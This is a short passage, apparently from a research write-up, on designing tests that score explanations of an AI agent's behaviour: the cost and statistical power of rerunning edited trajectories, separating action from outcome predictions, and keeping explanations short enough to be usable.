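Scoring explanations of whole trajectories would take more than this. CHIVE edits a prompt and samples a response, whereas an edit at step 3 of a run requires an environment that can respond to everything the agent does afterwards. With 5 to 15 edits and 30 reruns each, testing one behaviour would take 150 to 450 runs, or 7,500 to 22,500 actions if each run lasts another 50 steps. With 30 reruns per edit, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so detecting a small effect on the final result would take many more runs.

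The test should also score predictions of the next action separately from predictions of the outcome. Someone may understand the policy perfectly and still get the outcome wrong because they don't know what is behind the door. Giving every predictor the same model of the environment would remove most of that disadvantage. If most edits have no effect, a person who always predicts "no change" will score well, so the test should include enough edits for which rival explanations lead to different predictions.

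Finally, the explanation has to be short enough for a person to read and use. Otherwise a tree with 9,757 nodes, or a copy of the network itself, could get an excellent score.
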